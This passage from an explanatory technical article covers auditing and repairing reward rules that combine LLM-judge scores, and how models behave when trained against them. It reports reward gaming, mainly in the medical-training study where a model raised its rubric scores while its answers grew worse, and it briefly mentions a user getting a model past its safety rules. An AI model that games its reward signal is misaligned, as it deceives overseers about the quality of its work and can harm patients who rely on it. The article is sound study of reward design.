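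Narrowing the questions also shifts part of the difficulty to choosing them. Accurate scores for ten forbidden topics do not measure harmlessness if the dangerous answer concerns an eleventh. An overseer can at least see this gap by reading the list, but could not tell from a broad harmlessness score whether the judge had considered the topic.

Programmatic checks, such as counting words or testing whether code runs, are not influenced by a general impression of the answer, and a person can read exactly what they do. Their names can still be misleading. A word count measures length perfectly, but it should be called "length" and not "conciseness", because a 200-word answer may be concise for one question and padded for another. No comparably simple program can measure properties such as harmlessness, which depend on the meaning of the text. A rule that includes such properties will have to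 mix exact checks with scores from language models. A developer can mark the difference by publishing each model-based score's results on controlled edits beside its weight.

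## How can learned weights be audited and repaired?

A strange weight in a fitted rule can come from the labels, the evaluators, the sample of answers or the fitting procedure. Each cause needs a different repair, so an auditor has to find the cause before changing the weight.

The rule that Sprejer and colleagues fitted to ten judges is a good example to audit because harmlessness had little influence on it. In the earlier version Faustino described, the curves for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style rose steadily, while those for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or went up and down. In the later version, harmlessness ranked near the bottom of the ten judges, along with honesty and explanatory depth. An audit of such a rule has seven steps.

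| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect each evaluator's range of scores | Scores that barely vary, default values, missing scores | Scores that vary for the wrong reason |
| Plot each fitted curve | Flat, falling or jagged effects | The cause of the shape |
| Refit on resampled data | Weights that depend on which answers were in the sample | Faults that run through all the data |
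| Drop or shuffle one evaluator at a time | How far accuracy depends on it | Rare cases, and overlap if the auditor uses only one of the two methods |
| Score pairs whose right order is known | Wrong decisions by the whole rule | Failures that nobody thought to include |
| Count false accepts and false rejects per criterion | Evaluators that are too lenient or too strict | Errors that the human labels share |
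| Inspect the labels | Raters who reward the wrong thing | Qualities that never vary in the labelled answers |

### Score ranges and curves

Suppose 98% of 1,600 training answers have harmlessness scores between 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only 32 answers then determine the harmlessness curve below 3, although the plotted line looks equally solid everywhere. A histogram under the curve shows where there are few answers.

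The auditor should also count missing scores. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short science answers against lists of ten claims, and for 30 answers the software could not extract all ten verdicts. The judge got 4.7% of the remaining verdicts wrong, but its error rate rises to 18.3% if every missing verdict counts as an error. A combination rule also needs a way to handle missing scores, and filling them in with a default value can distort a fitted curve.

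The plots in Faustino's post, from a section that his teammate Fernando Avalos wrote, show partial dependence. To calculate it for judge $k$ at a score $v$, replace that judge's score with $v$ in every answer, leave the other scores alone, and average the results:

$$PD_k(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, s_{i,-k}),$$

where $s_{i,-k}$ stands for the other judges' scores on answer $i$. In an additive model this is just the fitted curve $g_k(v)$ plus a constant. A flat harmlessness curve therefore means that a change in the harmlessness score alone leaves the result where it was. It does not mean that harmful and harmless answers get the same result, because other judges may react to the harm. Oscillation is harder to explain as a preference, since few people would like an answer less as it goes from slightly harmful to safe. A flexible curve fitted to few or noisy scores is a more likely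 reason.

### One minus the p-value

Sprejer and colleagues ranked the judges by an importance measure,

$$\text{importance}_k = 1 - p_k.$$

The p-value $p_k$ is the probability of getting a curve at least as far from flat as the fitted one if judge $k$ had no effect. A small p-value is evidence of some effect, but it does not measure the effect's size or direction. A steeply falling harmlessness curve would make the rule reward harm, yet its importance would be near 1.

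The measure also depends on the amount of data. Suppose a judge has a fitted slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 on 400 answers, which gives an importance of 0.68. With 1,600 answers and the same slope, the standard error halves and the importance rises to 0.95. With 6,400 answers it is 0.9999, although the judge's effect on the rule is the same in all three cases.

Low importance scores are even less informative. If a judge has no effect and the test is valid, every p-value is equally likely, so the judge's importance is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Harmlessness's low rank shows that these data contain weak evidence of an effect. It can't establish that harmlessness has no effect, or that its effect is smaller than a higher-ranked judge's.

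To measure the size of an effect, an auditor can report how far the curve rises between a low score and a high one, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. For harmlessness, the rise from a plainly dangerous answer to a safe one matters more, even if dangerous answers fall below the 5th percentile.

### Refitting on different data

Sprejer and colleagues refitted their model 20 times, got much the same ranking each time, and concluded that the ranking reflected consistent patterns instead of noise. But the refits varied only the model's settings, changing the strength of the penalty on curved lines by up to 20% and the number of spline pieces by up to two. The researchers don't mention resampling the answers, and all the models in their comparison used the same training and test split. If the training answers happened to include a few unusual harmful ones, any effect on the ranking would appear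 in all 20 refits.

A bootstrap tests how much the learned curves depend on which answers were in the training set. The auditor draws 1,600 answers at random with replacement from the 1,600 training answers, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then refits the rule. The auditor repeats this a few hundred times and plots the range that contains 95% of the curves. If several answers belong to one prompt, the auditor should draw whole prompts, since those answers are not independent.

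For a weighted sum of standardised scores, a formula gives the approximate standard error of a weight:

$$\text{SE}(w_k) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{n\,(1-R_k^2)}},$$

where $R_k^2$ is the share of evaluator $k$'s variance that the other evaluators can predict. With an $R^2$ of 0.575 and 1,600 answers, a harmlessness judge that overlaps with no other judge has a standard error of 0.016, and a weight of 0.05 stands out clearly from zero. If the other nine judges can predict 80% of its variance, the standard error is 0.036, and the same weight could easily be zero.

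### Dropping and shuffling

Shuffling an evaluator's scores randomly reassigns them among the answers, destroying their information while keeping the fitted rule fixed. Dropping the evaluator removes it and refits the rule, so the other weights can adjust to compensate. For a least-squares weighted sum of standardised scores, shuffling evaluator $k$ lowers $R^2$ by $2w_k^2$, and dropping it lowers $R^2$ by $w_k^2(1-R_k^2)$, where $w_k$ is its weight and $R_k^2$ is the $R^2$ from regressing its scores on the other evaluators' scores.

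Shuffling a judge's scores and dropping the judge can give very different results. In the earlier example, the accuracy and completeness judges each have a correlation of 0.5 with people's ratings and 0.9 with each other. Each has a weight of 0.26, and together they reach an $R^2$ of 0.263. Shuffling either one lowers $R^2$ by 0.139, more than half of the total. Dropping either one lowers it by only 0.013, but dropping both lowers it to zero. An auditor who only dropped judges one at a time would conclude that neither was needed. When shuffling causes a large loss and dropping causes a small one, this suggests that judges overlap, and the auditor should then test dropping the overlapping judges as a group.

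*HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early system, used shuffling to decide which criteria a rubric needed. A language model split a task such as rating a conversation into criteria, GPT-4 scored texts on each criterion, and a small model combined the scores to predict human ratings. The system then shuffled each criterion's scores, kept the criteria whose shuffling most harmed the predictions, and split those into narrower ones, down to a third level. On conversations, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.616 with three levels and 0.600 with two. Replacing the fitted combination with a plain average lowered the correlation from 0.616 to 0.600 on conversations and from 0.617 to 0.555 on summaries. Liu and colleagues also found that a rule with only the most important criteria could perform about as well as the full set.

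That kind of pruning saves money when criteria duplicate each other. It is dangerous for harmlessness because shuffling measures a criterion's average importance over the test texts, so a criterion that matters in one answer in a thousand will look unimportant. Sprejer and colleagues suggest that their ranking could help developers find redundant judges, but they also want it to ensure that nobody overlooks harmlessness. A developer who used the ranking only to find redundant judges might delete the harmlessness judge.

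### Pairs with a known order, and error rates

To test for harmlessness, an auditor can insert a dangerous instruction into a safe answer and check whether the rule ranks the safe version higher. Mu and colleagues ran a similar check on graded synthetic answers before training. This kind of check tests the evaluators and the weights together, so it can reveal a dangerous rule even if every curve looks sensible. When the rule fails, the auditor can compare each judge's contribution to the two versions' scores and see which contributions should have lowered the dangerous version's score.

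Error rates measure the evaluators separately from the combination rule. A false accept is a verdict that an answer meets a criterion when it does not, and a false reject is the opposite. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports an overall error rate of 4.7%, but the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In one case it gave credit for an expansion valve in an answer about refrigerators that never mentioned a valve.

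Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five. The error rates are rough because the answers covered only 13 questions. The 95% interval for false accepts runs from 5.5% to 15.5%.

Ahmed, Sahai and Leong found a far larger imbalance in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, where 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty school programs. The judges recognised over 96% of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the incorrect ones. On a test set with mostly correct outputs, such a judge would have high accuracy but be a poor safeguard.

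To measure how often a harmlessness judge accepts harmful answers, an auditor needs answers that people have labelled as harmful, and a random sample may contain almost none. Even if the judge catches all 30 harmful answers in a sample, its true false-accept rate could still be nearly 10%.

### What the labels reward

A fitted rule can only reproduce preferences that the labels contain. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If the two answers in every pair are equally safe, the dataset can't measure how much annotators value safety. If the answers differ in safety and annotators choose the harmful one, the dataset records a preference that a developer may not want.

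Their method grew out of *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses a sparse autoencoder to break each text down into features and then selects those that best predict which answer people chose. One such feature is the use of several paragraphs and headings. In six well-known datasets, between five and ten features accounted for much of the preference signal. An auditor can therefore read a short list of the features that predict the labels and look for any that no evaluator was supposed to measure.

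Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a site for comparing anonymous models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. They report that relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a similar example from one real conversation, in which a user responded positively after getting a model past its safety rules. A low or negative weight on harmlessness would be correct for a rule meant only to predict such labels.

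Labels can also fail to record a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a person's labels shift with their state while rating. An auditor can test for both problems by showing raters some answers twice, at different times, and refitting the rule without the most inconsistent raters. If the harmlessness curve changes much, the fault is probably in the labels. But inconsistent raters may also hold different values from the rest, so removing them may change which values the rule reflects.

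### Why did harmlessness count for so little?

Sprejer and colleagues' result has at least four possible explanations, and their materials give some reason to suspect each one.

Perhaps few of their answers were harmful. The answers came from UltraFeedback, and nobody chose the sample to cover the range of harm. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that UltraFeedback's annotations focus on instruction following and truthfulness.

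The labels may have ignored harm. The researchers asked each simulated persona how much it personally liked the answer and told it to use its own taste. Of the fourteen persona descriptions, only the parent's mentions safety. The researchers had already fitted a separate rule for each persona, so comparing the parent's harmlessness curve with the engineer's would be an easy first test.

Another judge may have penalized the same harm. The truthfulness judge's instructions reserve the lowest scores for answers that include unsafe medical or legal misinformation, and the harmlessness judge's lowest band covers dangerous medical and legal advice. An answer with such content can lower both scores, and the fit may then put most of the weight on truthfulness.

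The harmlessness score may be noisy because its band for minor issues includes awkward refusals, repetitive quoting of policy and excessive apologies as well as vague safety advice. A clumsy but safe refusal can therefore score below 3, as can an answer with a minor but real safety fault.

Controlled edits can separate these explanations. An auditor could take 100 safe answers, add a dangerous instruction to a copy of each, and have people confirm that the added harm is the only relevant change. The same personas would rate both versions, and all ten judges would score each version several times.

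| Ratings after the edit | Harmlessness scores | Other judges' scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Hardly change | Too few harmful answers in the original data |
| Hardly change | Fall | Hardly change | Labels that ignore harm |
| Fall | Fall | Fall as well | Overlap with another judge |
| Fall | Hardly change, or vary between runs | Hardly change | A noisy or insensitive harmlessness judge |

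Several explanations can be true at once, so the auditor should check each against the original data. To check for scarcity, people can label a sample of the original answers and count how many are harmful. To check for overlap, the auditor can remove truthfulness and refit. If the harmlessness curve becomes much steeper, the two judges' scores were accounting for the same effect. To check for noise, the auditor can refit using the average of several harmlessness scores per answer. Random noise flattens a fitted slope. In a rule with one evaluator, the slope is half as steep as it should be when noise makes up half the variance of the scores. Averaging reduces only random variation, so the auditor has to compare the scores with human labels to find errors that the judge repeats every time.

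### Robustness tests

Sprejer and colleagues also tested the effects of faulty labels and faulty judges. To test faulty labels, they replaced a growing share of the personas with distorted versions. Some rated up to 2 points too high or too low, some added random variation of about 3 points, and some squeezed their ratings from 0–10 into 2–8. With random variation, $R^2$ stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the personas were distorted. The other distortions lowered $R^2$ more, especially the squeezed scale, and $R^2$ fell below 0.40 when half the personas were distorted.

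All of these raters keep their priorities and differ only in how they use the scale or how consistently they rate. The test includes no raters who ignore harm or prefer it, so it gives no evidence about the fault that matters most for the harmlessness curve. It also uses only $R^2$, which falls when predictions are on the wrong scale even if the rule still ranks answers correctly.

They applied the five order-preserving distortions to the judges' scores, which reduced the plain mean's $R^2$ by up to 40% and the additive model's the least. They attribute the additive model's smaller drop to its learning each judge's scale during training. This implies that they refitted it to the distorted scores, although they don't say so.

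If they did refit, an additive model could hardly have failed. Let $T_k$ be a distortion that turns a score $s_k$ into $T_k(s_k)$ without changing the order or merging different scores. The refitted model can undo it with the new curve $g_k(T_k^{-1}(\cdot))$, because

$$g_k\big(T_k^{-1}(T_k(s_k))\big) = g_k(s_k).$$

Every answer gets the same result as before if the splines are flexible enough to represent the new curve. This recalibration is useful when a developer knows that a judge has changed and has labels for a new fit.

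A rule already in use keeps its old curves when its judges' scores drift. Suppose its weights add up to 2.5, as they do when a mean of scores from 0 to 4 is stretched to a scale of 10. If every judge becomes half a point more generous, every result rises by 1.25 points. If the rule was unbiased before and the labels have a variance of about 7.1, as in the earlier version of the experiment, $R^2$ falls by 0.22, which is a 44% loss for a rule that started at 0.498. The loss is the same whether the weights were learned or set by hand. To measure resistance to later drift, a researcher would fit the rule on the original scores and then, without refitting it, distort only the test scores.

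### Matching the repair to the cause

If the original data contain too few harmful answers, the repair is to add comparisons that include them, in large enough numbers to affect the fit. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* used a training mixture that included PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which experts compared answers for safety and helpfulness. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied 26,874 of the roughly 796,000 examples, while UltraFeedback supplied 340,025. Until the new data exist, a developer can use a gate based on written policy for the part of the curve that lacks data.

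If the labels don't reflect harm, collecting more of the same kind will only reproduce the low weight. The developer can correct the harmful examples, as Movva and colleagues did, or collect separate ratings of harm. Either way, someone is deciding to override the raters' choices in these cases, and the documentation should record who and why.

Overlapping judges can be merged or given separate tasks. The judges for harmlessness, privacy and bias in the earlier experiment could become one safety score, with one curve that a reader can check. Merging truthfulness with harmlessness would hide a distinction that the overseer needs. It would be better to rewrite their instructions so that only one of the two judges penalizes dangerous misinformation.

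A noisy judge needs clearer instructions, repeated scoring or a replacement. Raising its weight would amplify the noise along with the signal.

Constraints on the fit are useful when the developer knows something that the data don't establish. A sign constraint requires a weight to satisfy $w_k \ge 0$. A monotonicity constraint requires a curve to satisfy $g_k(b) \ge g_k(a)$ whenever $b > a$. This would remove the oscillations from the harmlessness curve, but a flat curve also satisfies it. Monotonicity would be the wrong constraint for conciseness if people like short answers only up to a point.

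A minimum weight ensures that a judge's score affects the combined score. Suppose truthfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness a weight of 0, and their standardised scores have a correlation of 0.8. Requiring a harmlessness weight of at least 0.2 and refitting lowers the truthfulness weight to 0.44 and $R^2$ by only 0.014. Most answers' combined scores barely change, because the two scores usually rise and fall together. But if an answer is truthful and dangerous, with a harmlessness score three standard deviations below average, the harmlessness term subtracts 0.6 from its combined score. A truthfulness score about 1.4 standard deviations above average would offset this.

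Only a gate prevents such compensation. How well it works depends on the judge's false-accept rate at the chosen threshold. If the judge accepts 10% of harmful answers, the gate will let those through.

### Editing a weight until it looks right

An overseer who changes one learned weight also needs to change the others, because they were fitted to work alongside it. In the earlier example of two evaluators with a correlation of 0.8, the fitted weights were 0.78 and −0.22, with an $R^2$ of 0.378. If an overseer objects to the negative weight, the quickest repair is to change it to 0.22 by hand, but this lowers $R^2$ to 0.18, or to 0.33 if the combined scores are then rescaled. Forbidding negative weights and refitting gives weights of 0.60 and 0, with an $R^2$ of 0.36.

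Editing a strange weight can reduce accuracy, but testing can detect that loss. The greater danger is that the edit hides a fault in the labels or the evaluators, because the strange weight is often the only visible sign of it. If the harmlessness judge misses most harmful answers, setting its weight to 0.3 makes the rule look careful but hardly changes which answers win. Later readers may also mistake the new weight for an estimate of what people value, when it records what one overseer expected to see.

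If an overseer tries twenty weights and keeps the one that ranks the most known pairs correctly, the overseer has fitted the rule to those pairs, and a high pass rate on them is weak evidence that the weight is right. It is safer to write down the suspected cause of the error and the expected effect of the edit before making it, then test the edit on pairs that nobody used to choose the weight. Some edits are legitimate policy decisions, such as a minimum weight that overrules the raters. The overseer should label these as policy and list the weight that the data alone would have given next to each one.

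### Versions and drift

A complete record of a rule's version includes the weights, the exact model behind each evaluator, the evaluator's instructions and sampling settings, any rescaling, the treatment of missing scores, the thresholds, the labels used for fitting, and every manual edit with its reason. If a provider updates the model behind the harmlessness judge, the rule has changed even though every weight is the same.

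A developer can detect such changes with a fixed reference set of a few hundred answers, including enough harmful ones to measure false accepts. The developer scores the set again whenever an evaluator changes and at regular intervals in between. If the scores shift but their order stays the same, recalibrating may be enough. If the order changes, the evaluator is measuring something different, and the developer should repeat the error counts and the controlled edits. Software can do part of this work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for testing judges and lists sensitivity to prompts, a preference for long answers and poor calibration among their known problems.

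The reference set can't reveal a change in the answers the rule receives, because its own answers never change. Faustino expected training data to become outdated as language models improved. If a rule was fitted when most answers contained factual errors, its weight on truthfulness may have little effect once nearly all answers are accurate. New kinds of harmful answer may also fall in a part of the harmlessness curve where the rule had no training data. The developer therefore also needs fresh samples from actual use, with new human labels for some of them, and should refit the rule when its errors on those samples grow. A developer who keeps the previous rule and its evaluators can score the same answers under both versions and read the ones whose ranking has changed.

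## What happens when a model is trained against the rule?

A developer usually tests a combination rule on ordinary answers, where rare mistakes hardly affect its accuracy. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets the top score for a bad reason, and no other answer reaches that score. Keeping the best of 16 answers then selects a bad one on only 1.6% of prompts, but keeping the best of 1,024 does so on 64%. Go and colleagues found that their standard reward model was much more prone than their readable rules to errors of this kind as selection became stricter.

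Training can go further, because it changes which answers the model writes. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of answer $a$, $r(a)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the highest penalized reward comes from

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

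Suppose the rule gives the bad answers 1.0 and all others 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of bad answers rises from 0.1% to about 5%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it rises to about 75%, so the same rule is now wrong about most of the answers it scores. A real training run may stop well short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

Compensation makes such errors easy to find. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion of weight 5 and five easy criteria of weight 1 each. An answer that fails the critical criterion but meets the other five scores 5/10, the same as an answer that meets only the critical one. Raising the critical weight to 6 ranks these two answers correctly, 0.55 to 0.45, but the rule still rewards every easy criterion that the model learns to meet.

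Training also depends on what the model can already do. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer meets a criterion with share $w$ of the total weight, and suppose training adjusts $p$ through a logistic function. The slope of the expected reward with respect to that function's input is $w\,p(1-p)$. If the model meets the critical criterion in 2% of its answers and each easy one in half, the slopes are $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0098$ for the critical criterion and $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ for each easy one. Each easy criterion therefore has about 2.5 times as much influence as the critical one on the first steps of training, although it has only a fifth of the critical criterion's weight.

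### Higher scores, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, documents this failure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts, each with a rubric of 20 to 30 criteria. At each of 300 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts. A judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts.

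They then evaluated the model on two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. "Coverage" is the score on criteria specific to each example, similar to those in the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have reported an improvement. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model gave a 10,900-character reply that met neither of the clinicians' criteria for the case.

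A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring for both measures, so neither directly measures medical benefit. On a test of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, and the average physician scored 0.65. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. On writing tasks, the same two judges almost always preferred the trained model, so training on a weighted sum does not always make answers worse.

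The researchers attribute this to the way a sum awards a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may add as many points as a reminder to drink water, even though the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks and the reminder takes almost none.

Before training the model against the rule, the researchers edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, gain a medical term and still receive a higher reward. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion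 forbade it.

### Keeping the criteria and changing the sum

To find out whether the sum was to blame, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the verdicts became a reward. One version put the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if an answer met all of it. If group $k$ has weight $W_k$ and $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

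$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Suppose a group contains a hard criterion that the model meets 20% of the time and two easy ones that it meets 90% of the time, all independently. Raising the probability of the hard criterion by 0.1 raises the chance of completing the group by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$. The same increase on an easy criterion adds only $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.018$, so the model now gains more from improving on the hard criterion.

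The researchers' own method, ProRubric, also rewrites the criteria. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, such as one that denies all credit for the group if the answer delays urgent care. Under ProRubric, adding the needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
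|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical weights tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and holistic scoring recovered slightly more. Shorter answers recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The training material doesn't explain it either, because a model trained to imitate example answers from the same source reached 66.3.

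The researchers labelled 13.5% of the criteria critical, tripled their weights and gave formatting and duplicate criteria a weight of zero. Appropriateness did not improve, which matters most to anyone who hopes to fix a rule by editing its weights. If the original weights were equal, the critical criteria rose to about 38% of the total, and most of the reward still came from the other criteria.

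A strict all-or-nothing rule was not essential either. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, about the same as the strict version. None of the successful versions rewards any criterion separately.

The sum was only part of the cause. When the researchers kept the weighted sum but added a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly as high as with grouping. Some gain was likely because the new criterion is close to the clinicians' own criteria, but the result shows that the original rubrics had left something out. ProRubric with the same criterion reached 43.1, still well below the untrained model.

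ProRubric falls short partly because it still adds up the groups, so extra material can earn credit. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters. Merging everything into one group prevents this, but in about two thirds of the sets of eight answers, all eight then received the same reward, so those sets provided no training signal. Coverage fell to 33.5, and appropriateness stayed at 36.9.

Grouping also makes the results somewhat harder to read. In these experiments the judge returned one verdict per group, so an overseer could see that an answer failed "urgent care" but not which requirement it missed. A developer could ask the judge for a separate verdict on each requirement and multiply them afterwards, but this would create more chances for one wrong verdict to cancel a group's credit.

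### Gates on essential criteria

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the gate outside the judge. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and the reward is a weighted sum that drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. In the rubric with weights 5 and 1, an answer that fails the critical criterion gets 0 instead of 0.5, however many easy ones it meets.

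They tested the method on questions about images with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads both images and text. The model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks before training. On three training sets, training that checked only the final answer raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while the method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The method also changed how the evaluators worked and how their scores were scaled, and no experiment removed the gate alone, so these results don't show how much the gate contributed to the improvement over answer-only training.

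A gate can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If the model meets an essential criterion in 5% of its answers, all eight answers to a prompt will fail it about 66% of the time and get zero. A weighted sum would still distinguish these answers, but only by the lesser criteria, so it would teach the model to meet those while failing the essential one. It may be better not to teach the model that, but the developer still needs another way to teach the essential skill, such as easier prompts or worked examples.

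The gate is easy to read, but its inputs are not, because Yu and colleagues first stretch each criterion's scores across the answers to a prompt so that small differences count. If every answer scores above the pass threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. An answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria can therefore end up with 0.5 on both, and a total reward of zero, because the other answers scored 0.99. A person can't work out that reward from the answer's own scores.

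### Withholding credit when a prerequisite fails

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, from June 2026, uses a softer method called GEAR. A language model draws a graph for each rubric, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. For example, an answer should get little credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. Let $p_i$ be the judge's score for criterion $i$ and $\hat q_i$ its adjusted score. A criterion without prerequisites keeps its original score, and every other one gets

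$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if prerequisite $j$ fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 where a criterion applies only under some condition, such as a required disclaimer that matters only if the answer gives medical advice.

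If an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but 0.1 for factual grounding, making factual grounding a strong prerequisite reduces the 0.9 to $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.252$. In the rubric with weights 5 and 1, suppose all five easy criteria strongly depend on the critical one. An answer that meets only the easy criteria then scores 0.1, and one that meets only the critical criterion still scores 0.5.

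The researchers trained two 2024 models with a plain weighted sum, with hard gates and with GEAR. The hard gates used the same graph as GEAR but removed all credit when a prerequisite failed. The table gives the average score on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

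Hard gates did worse than no gates, probably because judges make mistakes and one false "no" removes credit that the answer deserved. The medical rubrics each had about 11 criteria and 11 dependencies between them, which gave such mistakes many chances to spread. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gates kept only 23% of the credit that an answer deserved after meeting the prerequisite, while GEAR kept 65%. This is evidence against turning every dependency into a gate, but not against gating a few essential criteria with reliable evaluators.

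The placement of the arrows affects the score. On the medical benchmark, a graph with randomly rearranged arrows scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7, while GEAR scored 62.9. People who checked 180 arrows accepted 91.7% of them, but they did not look for missing ones. Writing each condition into the text of the dependent criterion and keeping the sum averaged 70.2 across models and benchmarks, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR. A developer can get more than half of GEAR's gain this way, and nobody has to read a graph.

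A higher rubric score can also accompany worse answers, as the medical experiment showed, so evaluating GEAR requires evidence from outside the rubric. In a blind test on 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers seemed to follow the rubric, not whether the content was correct. Nobody has reported GEAR's effect on held-out clinical criteria like those that revealed the problem with the weighted sum.

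### How normalization can undo the weights

All of these rules produce a reward, but the training procedure may transform it before use. GRPO, the procedure in most of these experiments, converts the rewards for one prompt into advantages. An advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of an answer:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

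For two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. With total rewards of 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because the difference and the standard deviation both double. With two answers per prompt, the stated weights therefore determine only which answer wins. Two answers that differ only in an easy criterion of weight 1 produce as strong an update as two that differ only in the critical criterion of weight 5. Larger groups preserve the relative distances between answers, but a prompt where the answers differ only in trivial ways still counts as much as one where they differ in something vital.

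*BalCapRL* (2026) adds that different mixtures of rewards with the same total are indistinguishable. In the example, the two answers that scored 0.5 get the same advantage whatever else is in their group, even though only one met the critical criterion.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each reward separately and then add the results:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k \,\frac{r_{kj} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_k)}.$$

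A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch. With two yes/no rewards of equal weight and two answers, the advantages before that step are −0.71 and 0.71 if one answer scores higher on one reward and the answers tie on the other. If one answer scores higher on both, the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41, so meeting two criteria now counts for more than meeting one.

In five training runs on tasks that require calling software tools, separate normalization raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but the model trained that way never learned the required format.

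Liu and colleagues also found that weights can fail when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, which makes correctness a gate. The table shows results on AIME, a set of competition problems, with both weights at 1.

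| Length reward | Normalization | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | Total | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | Total | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | Separate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

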